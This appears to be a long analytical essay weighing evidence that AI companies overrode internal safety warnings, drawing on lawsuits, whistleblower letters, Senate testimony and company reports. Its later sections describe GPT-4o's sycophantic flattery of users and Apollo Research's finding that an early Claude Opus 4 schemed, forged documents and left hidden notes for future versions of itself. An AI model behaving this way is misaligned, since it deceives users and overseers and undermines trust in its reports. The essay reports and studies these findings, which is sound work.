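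The second phase is unlikely to reveal much about launches. It concerns whether OpenAI and Microsoft used investment terms, exclusive licences and computing contracts to shut out competitors, and the judge has expressed doubts about those claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk are also pending. On July 1 the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. The talks are confidential, and Proctor will tell the court only whether they took place and whether they ended the dispute.

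### The complaints by users' families

Another set of plaintiffs has built its cases around a launch. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more complaints over deaths and mental breakdowns. A California court brought twelve such cases together in February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and by June there were at least 18.

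Each complaint makes claims about what ChatGPT wrote and about what happened inside OpenAI in the spring of 2024, and the evidence for the first is stronger. The families usually have the conversations, which are firsthand and dated. OpenAI can dispute their context or what caused a death, but it has its own copies and could quickly expose an invented message. The families have no such record of events inside OpenAI, so their lawyers had to rely on information that was already public.

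The November complaints allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). They claim that Altman learned Google would present its Gemini model on May 14, 2024, and ordered GPT-4o released the day before. Florida, which sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, makes a similar charge and also alleges that safety staff demanded more time and that "Altman personally overruled them", as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

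Much of this matches the *Washington Post*'s July 2024 story about the rushed tests. The lawyers present the word "squeezed" as an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team. It is the word the company's unnamed representative used to the *Post*. The table shows how well other evidence supports each allegation.

| Allegation about GPT-4o | Where the support comes from | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
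| OpenAI squeezed the final tests into about a week | The *Post*'s sources, and the company's representative | Strong |
| OpenAI did only one week of testing | Contradicted by its system card, which dates outside testing from early March | Weak |
| It chose May 13 to get ahead of Google | The two dates, which are public | Good for the timing, weaker for the motive |
| Altman overruled staff who asked for more time | The *Post* reported complaints but described no such refusal | Unproven |
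| Senior safety researchers resigned in protest | Leike resigned with a public criticism that did not name GPT-4o; Sutskever's farewell was friendly | Partly supported |

The claim that Altman overruled his staff matters most because it would establish that someone with the power to stop the launch set the warning aside. That is the hardest to prove of the five claims that make up "they ignored the warnings". The claim about Altman also has the least public evidence behind it. An email from him refusing the extra time would be nearly conclusive, as would testimony from someone he refused, if OpenAI's messages supported it.

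Florida's complaint quotes one internal document, an email in which Leike told the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and putting products and revenue first. Because he wrote it while he still worked there, it is far better evidence than a recollection. But the quoted passage is about the company's priorities, not GPT-4o's tests, so it makes the accusation that OpenAI rushed more believable without showing who decided what.

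Even if OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o, that would not by itself establish that the company caused a death. Another month of tests for catastrophic misuse might have shown nothing about how the model talked to a lonely or suicidal person. The family of Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer who died in July 2025, counted about 41 times that she told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Their count begins in January 2024, four months before GPT-4o came out, so any messages from those months were to an earlier model. To connect the rushed launch to a particular death, a family would need evidence that longer or different tests would have found the problem and that OpenAI would have fixed it.

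In October 2025, the Raines added an allegation that is easier to check. They claimed that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm in the year before Adam died by telling the model to stay in conversations it would once have refused to continue. OpenAI publishes versions of those rules, so outsiders can compare the wording before and after. Finding out why the company changed them would require its internal messages.

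The number of lawsuits adds very little to the evidence about the launch. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. They share outside counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight complaints show that each official thought the case worth pursuing, but not that eight teams investigated the facts separately.

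Public accounts of these cases have dealt mostly with the complaints and OpenAI's legal arguments, rather than test schedules or messages obtained in discovery. Both sides can request evidence in discovery, and what became public early on concerned the family. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial.

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyers replied that OpenAI was ignoring the evidence that it had rushed GPT-4o to market. A defendant's answer is weak evidence about a launch, because its lawyers must contest whatever they can, and California lets them use a single sentence to deny every allegation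 in an ordinary complaint.

OpenAI could win without any court deciding how long it tested GPT-4o. In the coordinated cases it has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", and US law's strict rules on defective products do not cover services. In a Florida case over an April 2025 university shooting, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling for OpenAI on either ground would not settle the accusation, reported by the *Post*, that it rushed the launch.

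### Unnamed former employees in court

Complaints sometimes quote insiders without naming them, much as newspapers do. This is especially common when shareholders claim that a company deceived them, and OpenAI's planned stock market listing would expose it to such suits. American judges have thought carefully about how much weight to give these unnamed witnesses.

In most civil suits, a complaint needs only enough facts to make the claim plausible. In 1995, Congress set a stricter standard for shareholders who sue for fraud. Their complaint must state facts that strongly suggest the defendant knew of the deception or was reckless about it. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

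About five weeks later, a federal appeals court in Chicago applied that rule in *Higginbotham v. Baxter International*. Shareholders of the medical company Baxter relied on five confidential witnesses, some of them former employees, to argue that its managers had known of a fraud at its Brazilian subsidiary. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a court cannot weigh competing explanations without knowing who is speaking, since the witnesses might have a grudge, be lying, or not exist. He concluded that courts must discount such allegations, usually steeply.

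*City of Livonia v. Boeing* (2013), decided by the same court, shows the risk of relying on a complaint's confidential source. Shareholders accused Boeing of hiding a failed test on the wings of its 787 aircraft. Their complaint survived a motion to dismiss because it cited a confidential source, described as a senior Boeing engineer who had seen proof that executives knew of the failure. When Boeing's lawyers questioned the man under oath, he denied nearly everything the complaint attributed to him and said he had worked for a contractor, not Boeing.

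An investigator working for the shareholders' lawyers had passed his account to the lawyers who wrote the complaint. None of those lawyers had spoken to him, and she had told them she could not verify his story. She may have exaggerated what he said, or he may have told her the truth and lost his nerve when he had to repeat it under oath. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit without needing to know which, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider penalising the lawyers.

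Courts do not always discount allegations from confidential sources. When the *Tellabs* case returned to the federal appeals court in Chicago in 2008, the judges accepted such sources because there were many of them and the complaint described jobs that would have given them firsthand knowledge. The Ninth Circuit likewise asks whether a complaint describes an unnamed witness in enough detail to show that he was in a position to know. These tests are close to the Associated Press's rules for anonymous sources, but a judge has less information than an editor, who knows the source's name and can ask the reporter about him.

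The families' suits do not have to meet the higher pleading standard for shareholder suits, so their lawyers can allege, without identifying a witness, that Altman overruled his staff. A reader can still apply Easterbrook's reasoning and give more weight to a complaint in which "a former member of the preparedness team who attended the April meeting" describes a refusal than to one that merely asserts it, and more still to the same person's sworn testimony.

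### What the public does not see

Most of what a company hands over in discovery never becomes public. The parties usually agree on a protective order, approved by a judge, that lets each side mark documents confidential. The other side may use those documents only for the case and often may show them only to its lawyers and experts. A document normally reaches the public only if someone files it with the court or shows it at trial, and even then a party can ask the judge to keep it sealed. Federal judges in California generally demand strong reasons before they seal evidence that bears on the outcome, which is one reason the Musk trial was so revealing. Even so, the exhibits in that case are only the few documents that lawyers for one side or the other found useful. A routine email showing that an executive had read a warning and ordered a fix would have helped neither Musk's argument nor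 OpenAI's defence about dates.

Settlement terms can stay hidden even from other parties to a lawsuit, and newspapers have even less chance of seeing them. Musk's company SpaceXAI settled with Apple in an antitrust case over ChatGPT's place on Apple's devices. OpenAI, still a defendant, asked to read the agreement, arguing that its terms might undermine the claims against it. The judge read it privately (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, and OpenAI could not see it (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

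A settlement is only slight evidence that the accusation was true. A company has the strongest reason to settle when discovery has turned up something it does not want a jury to see, but it may also settle an unfounded claim to avoid the expense of a trial or a public fight with a bereaved family. A settlement can also end the search for better evidence, since protective orders commonly require the other side to return or destroy confidential documents once a case is over. If the families suing OpenAI settle before trial, the lawyers who have read its schedule for testing GPT-4o may be unable to say what was in it.

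## What do open letters, named whistleblowers and Senate testimony show?

Since 2024, several employees who objected to a launch have signed open letters, given interviews under their own names or testified before the US Senate. Readers know who is speaking and can usually find out what job that person held at the company and when.

Whistleblowers, Senate witnesses and people who sign open letters tend to mix judgments with claims about events. "OpenAI puts products before safety" is a judgment about a company's culture. Someone who worked there for years may be well placed to make it, but no single document could prove it wrong, and a colleague may honestly disagree. "Microsoft showed an early GPT-4 to users in India before the safety board had reviewed it" describes an event, and Microsoft's records could confirm or refute it. Readers can tell the two apart by asking what record would prove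 the statement false.

### The *Right to Warn* letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The six anonymous signers were all from OpenAI and included all four who still worked there. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

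The signers argue that AI companies know much more than the public about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. They say confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling the public. The signers ask companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also ask companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed.

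The whistleblowers name no model, no launch and no warning that anyone ignored. The technology newsletter Platformer headlined its commentary *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Their silence doesn't show that they had nothing specific to tell, because the confidentiality agreements they were protesting may have prevented them from telling it.

A signature is good evidence that the signer believes the text, especially if she risked something by signing. How likely the belief is to be true depends on what she has seen, and thirteen signatures on the same text are not thirteen accounts of events. More than 700 OpenAI staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, while 11 current and former staff signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. These counts don't show how well he ran the company, and neither letter described a launch.

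An unnamed signature is weaker evidence than a named one, because the reader has to trust that the organisers checked who the person was. The count is also uncertain. The *New York Times* wrote of nine current and former OpenAI employees, two fewer than the letter lists. Leaving out the two unnamed former employees would account for the difference, but the newspaper does not explain its figure.

A signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, is evidence of the signer's view on how fast companies should develop AI. It would be evidence about a launch only if the signer also described a particular release and how they knew what happened before it.

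### Bing in India

The only detailed accusation about a launch that accompanied the *Right to Warn* letter came in a *New York Times* interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. JL (2024) reposted the updated article, by Kevin Roose.

Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Someone had told him that Microsoft did not have the approval of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). He also said the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

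His knowledge of the missing approval was therefore secondhand. Some readers may also have distrusted him because he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw gave them another reason when he said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

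After the article came out, Microsoft reversed itself. "After more research, we found that Bing did run a small flight," Shaw said, meaning a limited trial with real users. The trial included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Shaw acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, and said they received approval later.

Shaw's first statement was a flat, detailed denial, and it was wrong. He may have given it honestly after asking a colleague who did not know about the trial. Even a precise company denial is only as reliable as the records someone has checked. The second statement is very strong evidence that the review was missed, because Microsoft had nothing to gain from inventing that. It also shows that a man with an alarming view of the future can be right about a fact he heard from a colleague.

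The updated article reports that Microsoft confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but Shaw's words cover only the model and the missing review. Kokotajlo said the DSB did nothing about the wider release, while Shaw said the DSB approved it. Both could be describing the same decision. The DSB may have examined the model late and found it acceptable, or it may have approved, with little scrutiny, a model that users already had. Its minutes could show which happened.

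A syndicated copy of the article at NZ Herald still has the earlier text, in which Shaw disputes the claims. It does not mention Microsoft's later reversal, so its readers see only one former employee's word against a large company's. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the *New Yorker* investigation in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, dates the reversal to after the magazine's April 2026 article, almost two years too late.

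One surviving record from the time is a post on Microsoft's support forum from November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. In it, a user named Deepa Gupta quoted replies he had received from a chatbot called Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the replies but found them similar to those that Roose and others got from the new Bing in February 2023. Gupta posted eighteen months before Kokotajlo spoke to the press, so he cannot have been trying to support Kokotajlo's account.

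Gupta's exchange is evidence that a user had complained about disturbing output on Microsoft's own forum well before the new Bing reached the wider public. It does not prove that GPT-4 wrote the replies, because Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not at first revealed the tests in India.

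The passage on the DSB in Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) likewise lists GPT-4 as a model that went through review and does not mention the trial in India. The claim can be true even though some people in India had used an early version before the review. Whoever wrote the document may not have known about the trial, since Shaw apparently was still unaware of it the following year.

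#### What Campbell swore

Rosie Campbell's testimony in May 2026 is among the strongest named accounts of any launch because she gave it in court, where lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft could question her. She said under oath that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Microsoft had admitted this two years earlier, so her account adds little evidence that it happened. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and was there at the time, but she may have learned of the test from colleagues, as Kokotajlo did.

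Her assessment of the danger is more useful. According to TechCrunch, she said the model itself had not presented a huge risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", and she wanted reliable reviews in place before a more dangerous model came along. Like her concession about xAI, this answer did not help Musk, whose lawyers had called her.

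Campbell and Kokotajlo describe a review that did not happen, but neither describes anyone who warned against the test beforehand and was overruled. Madhyamam's summary reports that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If that is right, Microsoft set aside an objection to a specific launch. The summary also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the deployment at the time. Both reports could be true if more junior staff gave the advice, but a reader would need the magazine's own wording, or better the message itself, before relying on the claim that OpenAI gave it.

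The summary names Tasha McCauley as the director who heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. This is probably the hallway conversation in Hagey's article. TechCrunch reported that the episode was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. His silence misled them only if he already knew about the test when they met.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the *Right to Warn* letter, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". His judgment of OpenAI's reaction supports Kokotajlo's complaint about what came after the test. Hilton and Kokotajlo may have heard the same talk at work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

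### Four witnesses in the Senate

On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard four people who had worked in or overseen AI companies, at a hearing titled *Oversight of AI* (2024). Helen Toner had been a director of OpenAI, and William Saunders had been a member of its technical staff. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, swore in all four, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published the next day.

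An oath adds less to congressional testimony than it seems to, because US law already punishes knowingly lying to a congressional inquiry with up to five years in prison, whether or not the witness has sworn. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases and could hardly bring one over an opinion or a forecast. The witnesses had a reason not to lie, but the hearing did little to expose honest mistakes. Nobody from OpenAI questioned them, each senator had about five minutes at a time, and Blumenthal opened by praising them as experts "of conscience and conviction".

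Sworn testimony can also be secondhand. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, wrote that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples, the Indian test and the launch of GPT-4o, and attributed both to press reports. She had left the board six months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so she could not vouch for that story herself.

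Toner's account of the Indian test is somewhat stronger evidence. She was a director when it took place, and would probably have noticed if the press had got it badly wrong. She also said it reached tens of thousands of users, a figure not in Roose's article. That fits Shaw's "small flight", because it is a small number for a search engine. Toner told the senators she had confidentiality obligations, and she may have chosen public examples for that reason.

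Senator Josh Hawley read Toner an assurance that Altman had earlier given the subcommittee, that OpenAI tested every new system extensively, consulted outside experts and built in monitoring, and asked her whether it was accurate. She conceded that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, which OpenAI's critics rarely quote, and said the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She then described safety teams that get a product only a couple of weeks before its launch, but said she was not referring to any specific incident at OpenAI.

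Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, accused OpenAI of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Asked about incentives, he said the company would tell customers it was going to ship by a certain date, and only then work out how much safety testing it could do. This claim is more useful than the accusation because OpenAI's schedules could confirm it, but he didn't name a model it applied to. He also cited a model that OpenAI announced a few days before the hearing as a step towards biological weapons risk, but he had resigned in February 2024, so anything he knew about that model must have come from other people.

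The table sorts the main claims in the hearing by what could settle them.

| Witness | Claim | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Microsoft gave Indian users GPT-4 without the DSB's approval | Fact about a launch | Microsoft's admission already had, by June 2024 |
| Toner | Staff feared that OpenAI could not fully keep its safety commitments before GPT-4o | Fact about staff concerns, known from the press | Messages and test schedules |
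| Saunders | OpenAI set release dates before deciding how much safety work to do | General practice | Schedules for several launches |
| Saunders | Hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4 | Fact about security, not a launch | Access settings from the time |
| Saunders | At least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years | Forecast | No single outcome |
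| Mitchell | Companies usually leave their responsible AI staff out of critical decisions | Judgment about culture | Many employees' accounts, at best |
| Harris | Meta's two teams on which he worked no longer exist | Fact about staffing | Meta's records |

The forecasts drew press attention. The Decoder's headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, came from Saunders's prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human jobs. Whether he is right has no bearing on how OpenAI launched GPT-4. His 10% estimate is also compatible with either result, because a disaster with a 10% chance is unlikely but possible.

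The witnesses' forecasts affected how worried they were about the launches. Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products, and she said it depended entirely on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right, and fewer if they were wrong. Two people could agree on every fact about the GPT-4o tests and still disagree about whether OpenAI had been reckless if they expected different things from the next model.

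The testimony of Mitchell and Harris is useful mainly because neither worked at OpenAI. Mitchell said that when she joined Google in 2016, developers had incentives to launch products quickly and little room to think about foreseeable harm. She and her colleagues responded by creating model cards, short documents about a model's intended use and performance, partly because a model card was something a team could launch. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided safety teams because preventing harm left their members with nothing to show at performance reviews. Both accounts make it more believable that commercial pressure affects the whole industry, but neither witness identified a launch that went ahead over a specific warning.

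### A complaint that reporters could test

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, made an accusation that outsiders could check without company records. He had been testing Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, in his own time, and in December 2023 he began warning Microsoft that it produced violent and sexual images. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he got no reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, then took it down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

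In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He told CNBC that the tool had responded to the prompt "pro-choice" with demons and violent scenes, and had added sexualised women to pictures of car accidents without being asked to. CNBC's reporters tried his prompts and got similar images. Within days Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts.

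Given CNBC's results, readers hardly need to trust Jones to accept that the tool could produce such images. The results are weaker evidence of how often it did so. An engineer who spends weeks looking for failures will find many that ordinary users seldom see. The reporters also tested the tool in March 2024, so their images cannot show what Microsoft's staff knew when the company released it.

Jones's warnings came after the release, so they do not count as internal warnings about a launch. His case is otherwise unusually complete. His concern was specific, Microsoft received it in writing, and by his account the company refused his request to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. The images turned out to be the kind he had described. Microsoft may have judged that it could improve the filters while people kept using the product, which is a decision about how much harm was acceptable.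 The blocked prompts suggest that it could have acted on at least part of his complaint sooner.

### A warning before a release

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, and said that OpenAI had been able to reduce the serious mental health problems associated with the product. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised its change of testing rules that spring, replied two weeks later in a *New York Times* essay. The essay is one of the clearest accounts of a particular release that a named source gave in 2025, and Adler published it before the planned December date.

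Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, said his team found that users of a text-based role-playing game built on the company's model were generating sexual stories, some involving children or violence, and that the model itself sometimes steered them that way. OpenAI then prohibited erotic uses. Adler witnessed that discovery firsthand, and OpenAI's records from 2021 could disprove his account if he had invented it.

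Adler had left OpenAI before 2025 and did not claim to have seen the new safeguards, so his essay cannot show that an executive overrode staff who objected that year. But he asked OpenAI to publish evidence that the mental health problems had diminished, which gave readers a way to check the company's assurance. If OpenAI did not release figures on how often users showed signs of distress before and after its changes, readers would have only Altman's word.

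## What do the companies' own records confirm or contradict?

OpenAI did publish some of the evidence that Adler wanted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the company's safety staff sampled conversations after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people. Altman had claimed that the problem had shrunk, but a rate measured after the change cannot by itself show this.

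A company knows its own tests and meetings best, but it also chooses which of them to write about. The same document often contains both damaging admissions and flattering claims, so readers have to judge each statement separately. Even an admission can help the company, since owning up to a technical mistake may keep readers from asking who approved the release.

### The flattering update of April 2025

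In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The model praised users' ideas and endorsed their doubts or anger. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode within days of each other. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said its training had relied too much on short-term user feedback and had not considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post mentions no doubts before the release, so readers could reasonably have concluded that nobody at OpenAI had noticed anything.

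OpenAI published the rest on May 2, 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It trains a model partly by scoring the model's answers and adjusting it to give more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

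OpenAI had checked the new version in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which they called a "vibe check". OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and studied their ratings, preferences and usage.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the users' reactions, and conceded that "this was the wrong call".

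The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users too much, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This post establishes more of the accusation than any launch leak in the earlier sections. In it, OpenAI conceded that staff had raised doubts about this release beforehand, and that the people deciding knew of the doubts and went ahead anyway. They considered the doubts alongside the other evidence but gave them too little weight, which is strictly speaking different from ignoring them.

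According to OpenAI's post, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. This claim helps OpenAI, because overriding a vague concern is easier to excuse than overriding a correct diagnosis. It therefore deserves more suspicion than the rest of the post.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Staff called the new version HH. Four employees said users in the trial preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

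The article places the Slack channel before the release. If that is right, some staff had named the problem that OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged. Both accounts could be literally true, because OpenAI's statement covers only the hands-on testing, and the company admits that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The channel's dates and list of members would show whether the people who approved HH could have read the discussion. The employees spoke to the *Times* after OpenAI had published its account, which may have shaped what they remembered.

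OpenAI was least candid about the remedy. It wrote that users now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this version, GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. They said OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had already complained in a post that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, the version it replaced, and still too flattering.

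HH was available for less than a week. The *Times* described people who used ChatGPT for hours a day through that spring and summer, and it found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. Most of that use must have involved other versions, so the decision to go back to GG probably mattered more to those users than the one OpenAI apologised for.

Later accounts made the testers' warning sound firmer. The Decoder wrote that the Model Behavior team "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritise engagement. In the *Times* story, the team says that HH felt off, which falls short of advising against a launch. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, had kept closer to the evidence. On the day of OpenAI's second post, he wrote that the company had chosen its automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks.

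OpenAI also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was something it "didn't see as much even a year ago". Such use may have grown, but the concern about it was much older. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found some of the replies disturbing and detailed. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, use the technology. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her warning concerned a different product, so it was not an internal warning about the April update.

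In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. The promise alone is weak evidence, but OpenAI later made the kind of decision it had promised when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of how the model reported its actions to users.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

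Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 contains a warning that the company could have withheld. Before releasing the model in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, to examine an early version. Apollo tested it in invented situations, most of which included an instruction to pursue a goal at any cost.

Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future versions of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe this way, but it still wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

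Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour. They attributed most of it to the early version readily obeying harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. While investigating, they discovered that they had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that dealt with such instructions. They did not think this was the only cause, and they changed the training in several ways. In one test, the model was told to deceive an app's users. The early versions complied almost every time, while the released model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

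Apollo's advice concerned a version of the model that Anthropic then altered, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic released a model against that advice. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It based its belief that the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models" on similar tests of its own. In a later report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) noted that Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests. That explains why Anthropic did not rerun them, but it does not explain why Apollo did not rerun them on the final model.

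With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research published the missing comparison after the release, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one when testers gave it a goal without urging it on, but they found no significant change when they told it that nothing but the goal mattered. The released version's lower rate was still higher than that of any model in Anthropic's less powerful Sonnet line. Anthropic's reassurance was too optimistic if it was meant as a comparison with the Sonnet models.

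Apollo Research also qualified its advice. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the model would have, and it was still unsure whether the recommendation had been overcautious. It now called the advice a "soft recommendation" and suggested a better wording, which called on Anthropic to investigate the cause and do more safety training before deploying the model. Anthropic did both, so the disagreement was much smaller than the original sentence suggests.

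Apollo had also advised against internal use. Anthropic said that in the first week of internal use, before the release, another model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 coding sessions and a researcher checked the 50 or so most suspicious. Staff may already have been using a later version than the one Apollo tested.

No rule required Anthropic to follow the advice. Its policy at the time required tests of whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or act autonomously. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided what level of safeguards was needed based on the results. The wider tests for deception were a pilot. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position a month earlier, when a poor result on model behaviour did not usually block a release.

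Anthropic got some bad headlines for publishing the warning. Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice and noted that critics had recently faulted Google and OpenAI for delayed or missing model reports. Anyone who judged the three companies by the number of alarming findings in the press would have rated Anthropic lower for publishing the most. Anthropic also benefits from candour, because it markets itself as the careful company and could present the fault as one it had found and fixed. That is a reason to check its account of the fix, which Apollo has partly done, but not a reason to doubt the warning.

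A summary can also omit a warning without anyone meaning to hide it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments of new models with a line or two on each, and the entry for Claude Opus 4 omits the advice against deployment. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment but gives no reason. The lack of a warning from Apollo about that model does not mean that Apollo approved it.

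### The review of Altman's dismissal

In March 2024 OpenAI announced the results of an outside review of its board's dismissal of Altman and his return. OpenAI (2023) reported that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, had selected the law firm WilmerHale for the review. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

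According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

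WilmerHale concluded that the former directors' public statement on the day of the dismissal, which said Altman was not consistently candid with the board, accurately recounted their decision and reasons. This finding in their favour got less attention. The summary contains no finding that their distrust was unfounded.

The press still reported the outcome as an acquittal. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) is stronger than the article's first sentence, in which the review cleared him only of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. A chief executive's conduct can justify dismissal without requiring it. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, stressed the directors' failure to foresee the upheaval and to hear from Altman first.

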